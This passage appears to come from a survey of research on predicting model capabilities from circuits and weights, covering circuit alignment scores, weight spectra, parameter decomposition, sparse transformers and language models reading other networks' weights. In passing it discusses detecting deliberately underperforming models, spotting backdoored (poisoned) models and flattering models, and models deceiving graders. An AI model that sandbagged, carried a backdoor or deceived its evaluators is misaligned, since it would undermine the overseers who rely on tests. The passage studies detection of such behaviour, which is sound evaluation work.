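The last experiment used questions about sport, such as whether it is plausible that the footballer Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown. Sun divided the questions at random into five groups and measured stability as the similarity between the groups' soft circuits in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in writing before it answers, raised both accuracy and stability. The weights stayed the same, so stability depends on the prompt as well as the model, as a test score does. Sun notes that random groups only show how much the soft circuits vary from sample to sample. Part of the rise in stability may also have come from the measurement, because written reasoning gives the method more tokens to average over, which could make the scores steadier even if the reasoning were no more consistent.

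In *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi prove a link between performance and a related quantity, the Compositional Modularity Index. The index measures how consistently a network's intermediate representations respond when one part of a composite input changes, and they estimate it by activation patching. If the index is at least $\mathcal{M}_0$ on the training data, the extra gap in performance on new combinations of familiar parts is at most on the order of $1-\mathcal{M}_0$, plus statistical terms. A model that did badly on both familiar and new combinations could also have a small gap, so judging how good a model is still requires an ordinary test score.

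### Ranking image classifiers

A stricter test is to rank many trained networks by some property of their circuits and check the ranking against their performance. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) did this with image classifiers in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* "OOD" means out-of-distribution, which here refers to kinds of pictures the classifier did not see in training. Their smallest benchmark, PACS, has pictures of seven classes of things, such as dogs and guitars, in four domains: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained each classifier on three domains and tested it on the fourth.

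They find a separate circuit for each class in each domain, and expect a robust classifier to use similar circuits for dogs in photos and dogs in cartoons, but different ones for dogs and guitars. They derive three conditions that a measure of this must meet:

1. It must respond when the network routes its computation differently, even if the resulting activations look the same.
2. It must keep the similarity between circuits for the same class separate from the similarity between circuits for different classes.
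3. It must never rise when same-class circuits become less similar and different-class circuits become more similar.

Their Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) compares two domains. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the circuit for class $i$ in one domain and the circuit for class $j$ in the other, then

$$\text{CAS} = \bar{S}_{\text{same}} - \bar{S}_{\text{different}},$$

where $\bar{S}_{\text{same}}$ is the average of the similarities with $i = j$ and $\bar{S}_{\text{different}}$ is the average of all the others.

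Suppose the classes are dogs and guitars and the domains are photos and cartoons. The two dog circuits have a similarity of 0.8 and the two guitar circuits 0.6. The photo dog circuit and the cartoon guitar circuit have a similarity of 0.3, and the remaining pair 0.2. The score is

$$\frac{0.8+0.6}{2} - \frac{0.3+0.2}{2} = 0.45.$$

Suppose another classifier has the 0.8 and the 0.3 swapped, so that its circuit for dogs in photos resembles its circuit for guitars in cartoons more than its circuit for dogs in cartoons. Its score is $0.45 - 0.5 = -0.05$. The second condition matters because the average of all four similarities is 0.475 for both classifiers.

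The first condition is more doubtful. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that language-model circuits with little overlap could do nearly the same job, so a different circuit doesn't necessarily mean worse performance. In one proof, Banerjee and colleagues count a rerouted circuit as a failure because the new route might break in another domain. In another proof, they disregard rerouting that doesn't change the output. A score that compares only the shapes of circuits cannot distinguish harmful rerouting from harmless rerouting.

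The score nevertheless predicted performance well. Banerjee and colleagues tested it on 48 classifiers, which combined four architectures, four training objectives and three kinds of regularisation (measures against overfitting). On PACS, the rank correlation between the score and accuracy on the unseen domain was 0.88, compared with 0.73 for the simplest baseline, accuracy on labelled pictures from the training domains (validation accuracy). On the unseen cartoons, testing the classifiers in order of score would have found the best one within five tests, compared with seven in order of validation accuracy.

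How much better the score is depends on how one measures similarity between circuits. Banerjee and colleagues tried three methods. The treelet kernel, which they use for their main results, counts small tree-shaped patterns that two circuits share. The optimal transport kernel scores how well one circuit can be matched to the other as a whole, and the random walk kernel counts shared paths. The table gives the rank correlation with accuracy on the unseen domain for each method and for the baseline. (The treelet figures for PACS and Office-Home differ by 0.01 from those in the main comparison.)

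| Benchmark | Treelet | Optimal transport | Random walk | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Office-Home | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| DomainNet | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

With the random walk kernel, circuits predict performance barely better than accuracy on familiar pictures does. The number of neurons kept in each layer of the circuit also matters. On PACS, the correlation was 0.71 with five neurons and peaked at 0.88 with 30. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, it was 0.70 with 40 neurons and peaked at 0.79 with 164. The main results are these peak values, but finding the peak requires knowing how well the classifiers do on the unseen domain, which is what the score is supposed to predict.

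The paper's conclusion gives a correlation above 0.77 in every setting, but on individual DomainNet domains it ranges from 0.68 to 0.84. The six domain correlations average 0.76, not the 0.79 in the main comparison. Validation accuracy still predicted performance less well on every domain. On quick drawings, for example, its correlation was 0.52, compared with 0.68 for the circuit metric.

### What "weights alone" leaves out

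Banerjee and colleagues' procedure needs a good deal of data, although they ask whether one can predict performance on unseen domains "from a trained model's weights alone". They freeze a pretrained network, insert small trainable blocks called adapters at three places, and train these and a final layer for 30 epochs on labelled images from the source domains (those available for training). Then they switch off the adapter neurons one at a time and measure how much the score for the correct class drops on images of that class. This takes between about 1,500 and 6,100 runs per class, depending on the architecture. The neurons with the largest effects form the circuit.

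What the procedure does avoid is any picture from the unseen domain, which is useful when such pictures are hard to get. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that training adapters makes the method heavier than one that uses only weights. In most of the architectures, the circuits also consist entirely of adapter neurons, so they describe the parts that the researchers added and leave out the pretrained network's own. (The exception is the vision transformer, where the circuits include attention heads.)

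The source pictures also have to come from several domains. With only one domain, the score compares that domain's circuits with themselves, and its correlation with accuracy on unseen domains drops to about 0.39 to 0.52. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to find circuits on several kinds of prompt that bring out a capability and use them to predict performance on another kind. That could help an evaluator who has some successful prompts, but if no known prompt brings out the capability, there would be no circuits to compare.

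The circuits were fairly reliable. Circuits found on different samples of pictures from the same PACS domain had an average dissimilarity of 0.096, compared with 0.501 for circuits from different domains. So most of the difference between domains did not come from the kind of instability that affects circuit searches in language models.

The mathematical guarantee covers only part of the prediction. Banerjee and colleagues prove that a ranking of classifiers by measured CAS approaches the ranking by true average CAS as the number of sampled domains $M$ grows. For two classifiers, the probability of getting the order wrong is at most

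$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M\,m^2},$$

where $m$ is the difference between their true averages and $\sigma$ is how much that difference varies from domain to domain. PACS offers three source domains. With $M = 3$, the bound falls below 10% only if $m$ is at least 1.8 times $\sigma$. If $m$ is half of $\sigma$, the bound is 1.33, which is no restriction on a probability.

To infer the accuracy ranking from the CAS ranking, they assume that a classifier with higher accuracy on unseen domains always has a higher average CAS. They prove something close to this only for classifiers that are always right, whose circuits must be similar within a class and distinct between classes. For ordinary classifiers, they test the assumption but do not prove it. They interpret correlations below 1 as a sign that it holds approximately, with most of the ranking mistakes among classifiers with very similar accuracy.

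*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes two other circuit-based predictors for vision transformers: Dependency Depth Bias, for choosing a model before deployment, and the Circuit Shift Score, for monitoring it afterwards. It reports that these correlate with performance 13.4% and 34.1% better, on average, than existing substitutes for labelled tests. Banerjee and colleagues included both in their comparison. Among vision transformers on PACS, the Circuit Shift Score had a correlation of 0.98, against 0.91 for CAS, but on DomainNet CAS was slightly ahead, at 0.74 against 0.70. Both of the *Inside-Out* predictors need unlabelled pictures from the new domain, and the Circuit Shift Score also needs validation data from shifted conditions for calibration, so they save the work of labelling but someone still has to choose the inputs.

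### Predicting individual mistakes

A circuit might also predict which questions a model will get wrong. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested this with unusually small circuits. The method repeatedly removes the least important connections and trains a small add-on to the weights so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's output. It undoes any cut that lowers task accuracy too much or makes the model noticeably worse at predicting general text. Across four simple tasks and eight models, the resulting circuits were 8.1 times smaller on average than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified models.

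To predict mistakes, Senthil Kumar ran each prompt through the small circuit and calculated the margin, the score of the right answer minus that of the best wrong one. The predictions were scored by AUROC, the probability that a question the original model got wrong has a lower margin than one it got right. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The median was 0.894 over 11 combinations of task and model with enough errors to score. Circuits of the same size from the unmodified models reached 0.645.

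The whole model's margin would score exactly 1, because a wrong answer is by definition one with a negative margin. Calculating the margin therefore requires the answer key. Someone with the prompts, the answer key and the model can run the model and see which answers are wrong. This is more accurate than using the circuit and much faster than condensation, which took a median of 2.95 hours on a powerful graphics processor. When the unmodified models' circuits were allowed to be 1.3 to 500 times larger, their median score rose to 0.981, and some of these circuits contained all or nearly all of the model's connections.

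Senthil Kumar uses the error prediction for a different purpose, as evidence that a circuit found after changing the weights still describes the original model. It is reasonable evidence for that, as is the finding that the circuit picks the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test questions. But it was a weak test of prediction, because the test prompts came from the same generators as the prompts used to find the circuits. A more informative test would be to find a circuit on one kind of prompt and use it to predict errors on another kind, without running the full model on the second kind.

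### Estimating benchmark scores from weight spectra

Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, estimate a model's benchmark scores without running any prompt through it. They also don't look for circuits or try to split the weights into separate mechanisms. For each weight matrix $W$, they calculate the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. They then summarise how quickly the larger eigenvalues fall off:

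$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\left(\lambda_{n-i+1}/\lambda_{n-k}\right)},$$

where the $n$ eigenvalues are in ascending order and $k$ is half of $n$. If a matrix had just the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, the sum would be $\ln(8/2) + \ln(4/2) \approx 2.08$ and $\alpha$ would be $1 + 2/2.08 \approx 1.96$. With the eigenvalues 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are less spread out, $\alpha$ would be 2.82. Multiplying every weight by ten changes nothing, because only the ratios count.

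A standard transformer has seven such matrices in each layer, so a model's signature is a table of $\alpha$ values with seven rows and one column per layer. To compare two models, Zhang and colleagues calculate the rank correlation between matching rows and average the seven results. To estimate a new model's score on a benchmark, they find the three most similar models among those with known scores and average their scores, giving more weight to closer matches. A model's weight is one divided by its distance, which is one minus its similarity. If the three similarities are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96, the weights are 100, 50 and 25. With scores of 64, 62 and 55, the estimate is

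$$\frac{100\times 64 + 50\times 62 + 25\times 55}{175} \approx 62.1.$$

They tested this on 499 models from a public leaderboard, with 19 million to 70 billion parameters. In each of 100 trials, they used a random half of the models to estimate the scores of the other half. The table shows the average error in percentage points for their method and for two competing methods, EmbedLLM and LLMDNA, which run prompts through the model and use its activations.

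| Benchmark | Spectral signature | EmbedLLM | LLMDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 2.27 | 1.61 | 7.12 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 3.25 | 3.50 | 11.65 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 1.95 | 3.14 | 6.78 |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 2.99 | 1.96 | 3.43 |

The signature does about as well as EmbedLLM, with better results on two benchmarks and worse results on two. It takes 337 seconds for Llama-2-7B, while EmbedLLM takes 2,633. MMLU scores in this collection range from 23 to 70.67, so an average error of about two points is small.

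But the comparison leaves out the simplest baselines, which are to guess a model's score from its size or its family's average. Public leaderboards contain many fine-tuned copies of a few base models, and in a separate experiment with 128 models from eight families, Zhang and colleagues used the signature to match models to their base models with 98.4% accuracy. The method may therefore often be recognising that a model comes from, say, Llama-2-7B and reporting what such models usually score. That would still be a prediction, but looking up the base model in the documentation might work as well.

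The estimate needs no prompts for the new model, so it meets the second meaning of prompt-independent, a result calculated without running any input. But the reference scores come from ordinary tests and depend on how those tests are worded. Because the estimate is an average of reference scores, it also cannot exceed the highest one. If the best MMLU score in the reference collection is 70.67, no new model can get a higher estimate, even if it would answer every question correctly. The method would underestimate the models evaluators most want to know about, which are the ones that can do something their predecessors could not.

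Fine-tuning barely changes the signature. Fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B had a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with the original, as did several models after reinforcement learning. This could help detect deliberate underperformance, because a model that developers had fine-tuned to fail a test would probably still get an estimate close to the scores of related models. But a model that had lost a capability or gained a new one through fine-tuning would probably get about the same estimate, so the signature would hardly help to tell these cases apart.

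### Predicting what a different prompt would do

A good account of a model's internals should also help to predict how the model will behave when the prompt changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested this with an automated procedure called CHIVE. It runs a model 30 times on each of a set of prompts, and a language model acting as investigator looks for unexpected behaviour. The investigator then tries to explain the behaviour with 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt, reruns the model and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. In one case, misleading parameter names in a function apparently caused a Gemma model to make a coding error, which suggests that renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

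Karvonen and colleagues gave a second language model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript, a description of the behaviour and one proposed edit, and asked it for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. They checked its predictions against the measured outcomes. In some runs, the predictor could also use one of three tools, up to five times, to read the target model's activations. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words.

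None of the tools improved the predictions over reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, even after manual and automated attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better. Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because each had helped investigators in earlier experiments on models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour.

The tools sometimes helped. For the coding error, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the description "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the parameter names. But in other cases the output missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, which cancelled out the gains. The outputs nearly always described both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but these were usually visible in the transcript anyway, and the outputs almost never identified one as the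 cause of the other.

This is at most indirect evidence against using circuits for prediction. The tools could only read activations, whereas circuit researchers intervene on the network to find out what causes what. The experiment also concerned why a model did something, rather than how well it can do it. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted from GPT-2 small's circuit that a second mention of Mary would cause errors, but they needed a detailed account of one simple task to do so.

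Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. They say tools may be more useful for sophisticated behaviour like deceiving a grader, and note that nobody needs a tool when they can edit the prompt and see what happens. Still, they find it discouraging that the tools did not help with simple causes that anyone can check, and they recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive.

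Training on the results of the edits did help. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both became substantially better at this on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. In one test, the researchers planted a hint in a question, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and asked the model whether it would have answered differently without the hint. The training data contained no such hints.

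## Reading mechanisms from the weights without choosing a prompt

Researchers usually find a circuit by choosing a task and collecting prompts or pictures for it. An evaluator who worries about an unfamiliar capability cannot name the task. Several research groups therefore break the whole network into parts first and then work out what each part does. The weights are the same for every prompt, so a full list of the mechanisms in them would depend much less on the choice of prompts.

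A list of mechanisms is not yet a measure of capability. It might show that a network contains something that handles digits without showing whether the network adds correctly or which wordings trigger an attempt at addition.

### Splitting the weights into parts

One can treat all of a network's weights as a single long list of numbers, $\theta$. Parameter decomposition writes that list as a sum of other lists,

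$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C,$$

and looks for a sum in which each input needs only a few of the parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, illustrate the idea with a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store the fact may sit in several layers, but together they make up one part. Removing that part should change what the network writes about the sky and leave everything else alone.

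Attribution-based parameter decomposition trains the parts with three losses. The faithfulness loss penalises any difference between the sum of the parts and the original weights. For the minimality loss, the method estimates how much each part contributes on a given input, keeps only the top few, and penalises any difference between their output and the original network's. The simplicity loss penalises parts that use more layers or more directions than they need. Without it, the entire network could count as a single part, which would satisfy the other two losses but explain nothing.

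Braun and colleagues tested this method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms with small errors. But each part takes up as much memory as the network itself, so the method can't be used on large networks.

The stochastic version that followed in 2025 uses much smaller pieces, called subcomponents. Each belongs to one weight matrix $W$:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

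A subcomponent measures how far the incoming activations point along $v_c$ and writes that amount of $u_c$, so it does nothing when the activations have no component along $v_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents don't capture. For each token, a second network learns to estimate each subcomponent's importance as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between $g_c$ and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 therefore stays intact, while weakening one with an importance of 0 by any amount should not change the output.

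Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to apply this approach to a full language model. Their version doesn't rely only on random weakening. It also searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose weakening does the most damage. Suppose two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only ever removes everything unimportant at once could dismiss them both, although removing either one alone would change the answer. The training has five losses:

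- one for the damage done by the worst combination found;
- one for the damage done by random weakening;
- one for the number of subcomponents each token needs;
- one that adds a penalty for subcomponents that many tokens need, to split up any that do two unrelated jobs;
- one for the size of the remainder.

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the table that turns tokens into numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues left that table out and split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these ended up having an effect, and processing a token takes an average of 205 of them.

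The subcomponents often have a recognisable function. One pair, for example, detects "it" together with a linking verb such as "is". Some computations are spread over several attention heads, and a search for important heads would have split them up. Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they intended.

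Comparing losses, which measure how badly a model predicts the next token, gives a sense of how much of the model the list accounts for. The original model's loss is 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the subcomponents but no remainder, and 2.94 with only the subcomponents that have any importance on the current token. The original model had reached about 2.94 after 12% of its training, so the short description may be missing skills that the model picked up late, although an average loss is not enough to identify them.

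If the search runs for long enough, it also finds ways to wreck the model's output by weakening only subcomponents that are supposed to be unnecessary. The KL divergence between the weakened model's predictions and the original's, which is 0 when they are identical, is 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such searches would not necessarily be desirable. Still, inferring from an importance of 0 that the model does not use a mechanism would require a stronger guarantee.

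### Where text comes back in

The method produces this list without anyone naming a task, but it does need text. Four of the five losses are averages over samples from a large general collection, and the importance estimates describe what the model needs for that text. The fifth loss, on the remainder, uses only the weights. The researchers also work out what each subcomponent is for by looking at the passages where it matters.

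If the text contains none of the 5% of wordings that reach the adder, none of the losses would reward giving the adder a part of its own. The subcomponents and the remainder add up exactly to the original matrix, so they must still contain the adder's weights. But those weights could be in the remainder, which the method always treats as unimportant, or spread over subcomponents that mostly do other things. An inspector reading the labels would then probably find no adder. Adding the right wordings to the text might fix this, but would require knowing them.

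That is still better than a circuit search on a fixed template, because a large collection of ordinary text contains many thousands of tasks that no researcher would think of, and a mechanism that serves any of them may appear. It works least well for capabilities that ordinary text rarely requires, and a deliberately hidden capability would be an extreme case.

### Models with few weights

One can train a network to be less tangled from the start, instead of untangling it after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to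 only a few places, which limits how many unrelated jobs it can do.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning method learned which neurons and channels it could freeze at their average value while the rest still did the task well enough. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting these smaller circuits severely harmed performance on the task.

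The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another identifies which kind it is, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string. These parts have only 41 connections to the whole network, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found the circuit without data for the task. They are less hopeful about their other two examples. The parts of the bracket-counting circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some supporting parts that the researchers left out of the simplified account have another 1,217.

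The bracket circuit shows how a mechanism can predict performance. To decide whether a list is nested, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets in ten tokens give 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 100 tokens give only 0.02, so a long nested list produces a weaker signal than a short flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. An evaluator with this circuit would know that the model can count brackets and roughly how long a list can get before it fails. That is much closer to a measure of capability than a label like "bracket detector".

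The drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability. At a given size, a sparser model predicts code less well, though making it wider recovers some of the loss. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small modules that translate between their activations, so that a mechanism found in the sparse model could be looked for in the other. These results are preliminary. For frontier models, they suggest training the sparse partner on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception, which would still require choosing the task in advance.

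### One weight at a time

The 20 tasks cover only a small part of what such a model does. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to explain single weights without using tasks. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a body of text, and collected the places where its predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what those places have in common. To test a guess, they restored the weight only where the function predicted that it would matter. They counted a guess as good if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

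For example, restoring one weight only at the words "import" and "from" recovered everything. In another case, a neuron that seemed simply to detect numbers had nine incoming weights, and different weights mattered for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

The table shows the share of sampled non-zero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose explanation held up reliably on ten further samples of text.

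| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code (from Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In the last row, an explanation fitted to one sample of text looked right for one weight in eight, but almost none of those explanations held up. The rates also differed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

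Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their explanations cover when a weight matters, not what it computes. The explanations also can't express anything that a short Python function can't check, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. Rare skills are a further problem for measuring capability, because a weight's importance here is its average effect on the model's loss, and effects below about one millionth can't be distinguished from noise. If removing a weight raises the loss by 5, but only on one token in ten million, its average effect is half a millionth.

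### Connections in the weights and connections in use

Weights also determine how parts connect, and in principle one can read those connections without any text. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tested how far this goes in ordinary models. They used transcoders, which are small networks trained to imitate an MLP block with a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. Each feature has a direction $e$ that it reads from the residual stream and a direction $d$ that it writes to it. The influence of an earlier feature $i$ on a later feature $j$ at token $t$ is

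$$a_i(t)\,\times\,(d_i\cdot e_j).$$

Only the activation $a_i(t)$ depends on the prompt. The second factor is fixed, and one can calculate it for every pair of features.

WeightLens, a method from Golimblevskaia and colleagues, keeps the fixed connections that are far stronger than the rest and uses them to guess which words activate a feature. One feature in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has strong connections to "All", "all" and "ALL". When they traced the model on "The team completed all", the word "all" was by far the biggest contributor to that feature, which matched the guess from the weights.

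They disagreed about a feature in layer 20, which also activates on variants of "all". Its strongest connections to words were to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it, so the direct list of words was useless. On the actual prompt, the word "all" contributed most, and the feature in layer 18 contributed almost as much. The strong connection between the two features was visible in the weights, so an inspector could have got the right answer by going back one step.

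Such mistakes happen because the network has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions. If three features share two dimensions and their directions are evenly spaced, the directions are 120 degrees apart, and the overlap between any two is −0.5. Someone reading the weights would conclude that each feature strongly suppresses the other two. But if no two of them are ever active together, the model behaves as if these connections weren't there. Researchers call such connections interference.

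Gemma-2-2B has about 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 2,304 dimensions in its residual stream, so many tokens overlap with a feature by accident. WeightLens accepts a token only if its connection to the feature is at least 4.5 standard deviations from the average. If accidental overlaps follow a normal distribution, about one token in 300,000 passes the positive threshold by chance, or nearly one unrelated token per feature. Direct connections between features also omit context because they skip the attention heads, whereas the tracing method follows what those heads do with a word on a particular prompt.

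WeightLens therefore checks each candidate token by running it through the model on its own, and keeps it only if the feature activates. This removes "Penh", but it can also remove connections that matter. For example, the weights connect a feature for code that draws plots to an earlier feature for words like "plots" and "plotted". That connection makes sense, but neither word activates the later feature on its own. Only 33% of features in Gemma-2-2B, 59% in GPT-2 small and 25% in Llama-3.2-1B received a description that passed the check. These descriptions were generally clearer than those from methods that look at activations, but they missed more of what activates a feature.

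Another remedy is to weight each connection by how often its two features are active together. A connection of strength 3 between features that almost never coincide then counts for less than one of strength 1 between features that often do. This deals with interference, but how often two features coincide depends on the text used to measure it. Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that the corrected connections can differ a lot from the raw ones, so the choice of text matters again.

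A companion method, CircuitLens, handles features that depend on context. It takes text that activates a feature and traces which earlier words contributed through attention heads. One feature in layer 12 had seemed to respond to an odd mixture of words, but the tracing showed that it responds to things the text has already mentioned or marks as known, with words like "the" or "former". CircuitLens did best with 2.3 billion tokens of text, though it remained competitive with 24 million.

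Reading the weights alone works worst for context-dependent features. These are probably the features an evaluator needs most, because solving a problem usually means combining information from different parts of the prompt.

### Asking a language model to read the weights

*AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, in Hindustan Times, reported that Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published a blog post on 2 November 2026 in which GPT-6 Astra read another network's weights as plain text. Given the weights of four small networks that play video games, Astra named all four games without running anything. Using Python to analyse the weights of three small language models, it also named the language each had learned in all six attempts and found the attention heads that copy earlier text. It had more trouble identifying a model's behaviour, and failed in all four attempts to tell from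 the weights alone which of two versions of another small model had learned to flatter its user.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) repeated the game experiment with Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Both named the game in 12 of 12 cases and fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so they were using the weights rather than guessing. But most of the useful information was in the first layer, which records where on the board each kind of object appears, and a person can see this in a simple heat map. On three games the researchers invented, Astra worked out the layout but mostly missed the rules, such as which action does what.

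They also tested whether Astra could pick out a poisoned language model, one trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. It succeeded in all ten runs when the poisoning happened during the original training, in seven of ten when it happened afterwards, and in 23 of 32 cases when the poisoning was in an add-on to the model. It never found the trigger or described the bad behaviour. Its warnings could still help an evaluator decide which model to examine further, but they don't show what that model can do.

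Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, ran a broader replication with Claude Opus 5.5, writing the grading rules before each experiment. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. In small language models, whose weights it could analyse with code, it found the attention head that copies earlier text in all 15 attempts. But when asked which language those models had learned, it answered "English" all 15 times, although some had learned Python or Japanese in Latin letters. In 47 of 56 runs on small control tasks, it named the well-known task that matched the network's input and output sizes. Unlike Astra, it identified the flattering model in all six attempts, though Kundu also gave it the model's vocabulary and token table.

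In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) found the same reliance on familiar answers when Claude read image classifiers without tools. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures of animals and vehicles, Claude correctly identified two groups of outputs. Ahmed then reordered the outputs without changing the classifier's accuracy. Claude still found the two groups but gave the wrong class names, because it assumed the standard order. It also mistook a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognises animals. When Ahmed scrambled the weights of the CIFAR-10 network, accuracy dropped to 7.78%, below chance, and Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, though with only 45% confidence.

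A reader can recognise that a network resembles those trained for some purpose without knowing whether it serves that purpose well. Readers also struggle with larger networks. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that Astra without tools read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez suggested in the Hindustan Times article that the ability to read weights probably comes from training on people's earlier experiments. If so, readers may do worse on mechanisms that nobody has described.

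Training a model specifically to read weights might help. According to Ahmed, *Weight Oracles* (2026) does this for small transformers and simulates them with up to 99% accuracy, using code for the steps that involve no weights. But simulating a network means predicting its output for a given input, so an evaluator would still have to supply the inputs.

### From a list of parts to a measure

In one experiment, reading the weights did produce a complete account of a network. Astra had written a network for Breakout number by number, with only about 4% of its 20,486 weights non-zero. Goworek and colleagues gave the weights and the game's rules to Claude and, separately, to Astra, and asked for an equivalent Python program. Neither model could run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Both models also worked out that the network predicts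 where the ball will land, moves the paddle there and ignores the bricks.

Even here, the researchers measured the score separately by playing 1,000 games, in which the programs averaged 502.9 points, exactly like the network. Astra's network for standard Breakout scored 0.5 on a version with left and right swapped and 0.0 on one with the board upside down, although its mechanism is the same in all three games. Getting a score from the mechanism requires specifying the inputs it will receive, then either running it on them or calculating what it would do on average.

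Ordinary trained networks are much harder, because nobody has a complete program for one. A list like that of Bushnaq and colleagues could still help an evaluator choose prompts. If some subcomponents seem to handle sums, the evaluator could search for prompts on which their estimated importance is high, which might turn up unusual wordings that activate an addition mechanism, and then test the model on those prompts. If the model adds correctly, it has the capability, even if the subcomponents are poorly labeled. The evaluator would still be measuring the capability with prompts, using the list only to find them. None of these studies tested whether such a search works better than trying many wordings.

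Showing that a capability is absent would take more than a complete list of subcomponents. If each token uses about 205 subcomponents out of 10,000, there are far more possible combinations than anyone could inspect, and a dangerous skill might consist of ordinary operations in an unusual order. Automated readers are not yet much help with this problem. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing, writing and compressing weights. The best models could read small networks, but they could not tell an impossible edit from a difficult but possible one. An evaluator whose model keeps failing a test must similarly distinguish a missing capability from one that is hard to bring out.

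## Calculating performance from the weights by proof or estimate

Goworek and colleagues had a complete program for a Breakout network and still had to play 1,000 games to measure its score. Two lines of research try to calculate a network's performance from its weights instead. In one, researchers prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. In the other, they estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it.

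### A network that adds on a clock

An earlier result shows what a number taken from a mechanism can add to a test. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. The network represents each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies, $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and combines them with the trigonometric identities that students learn at school. The logit of each possible answer $c$ to $a+b$ is then roughly

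$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

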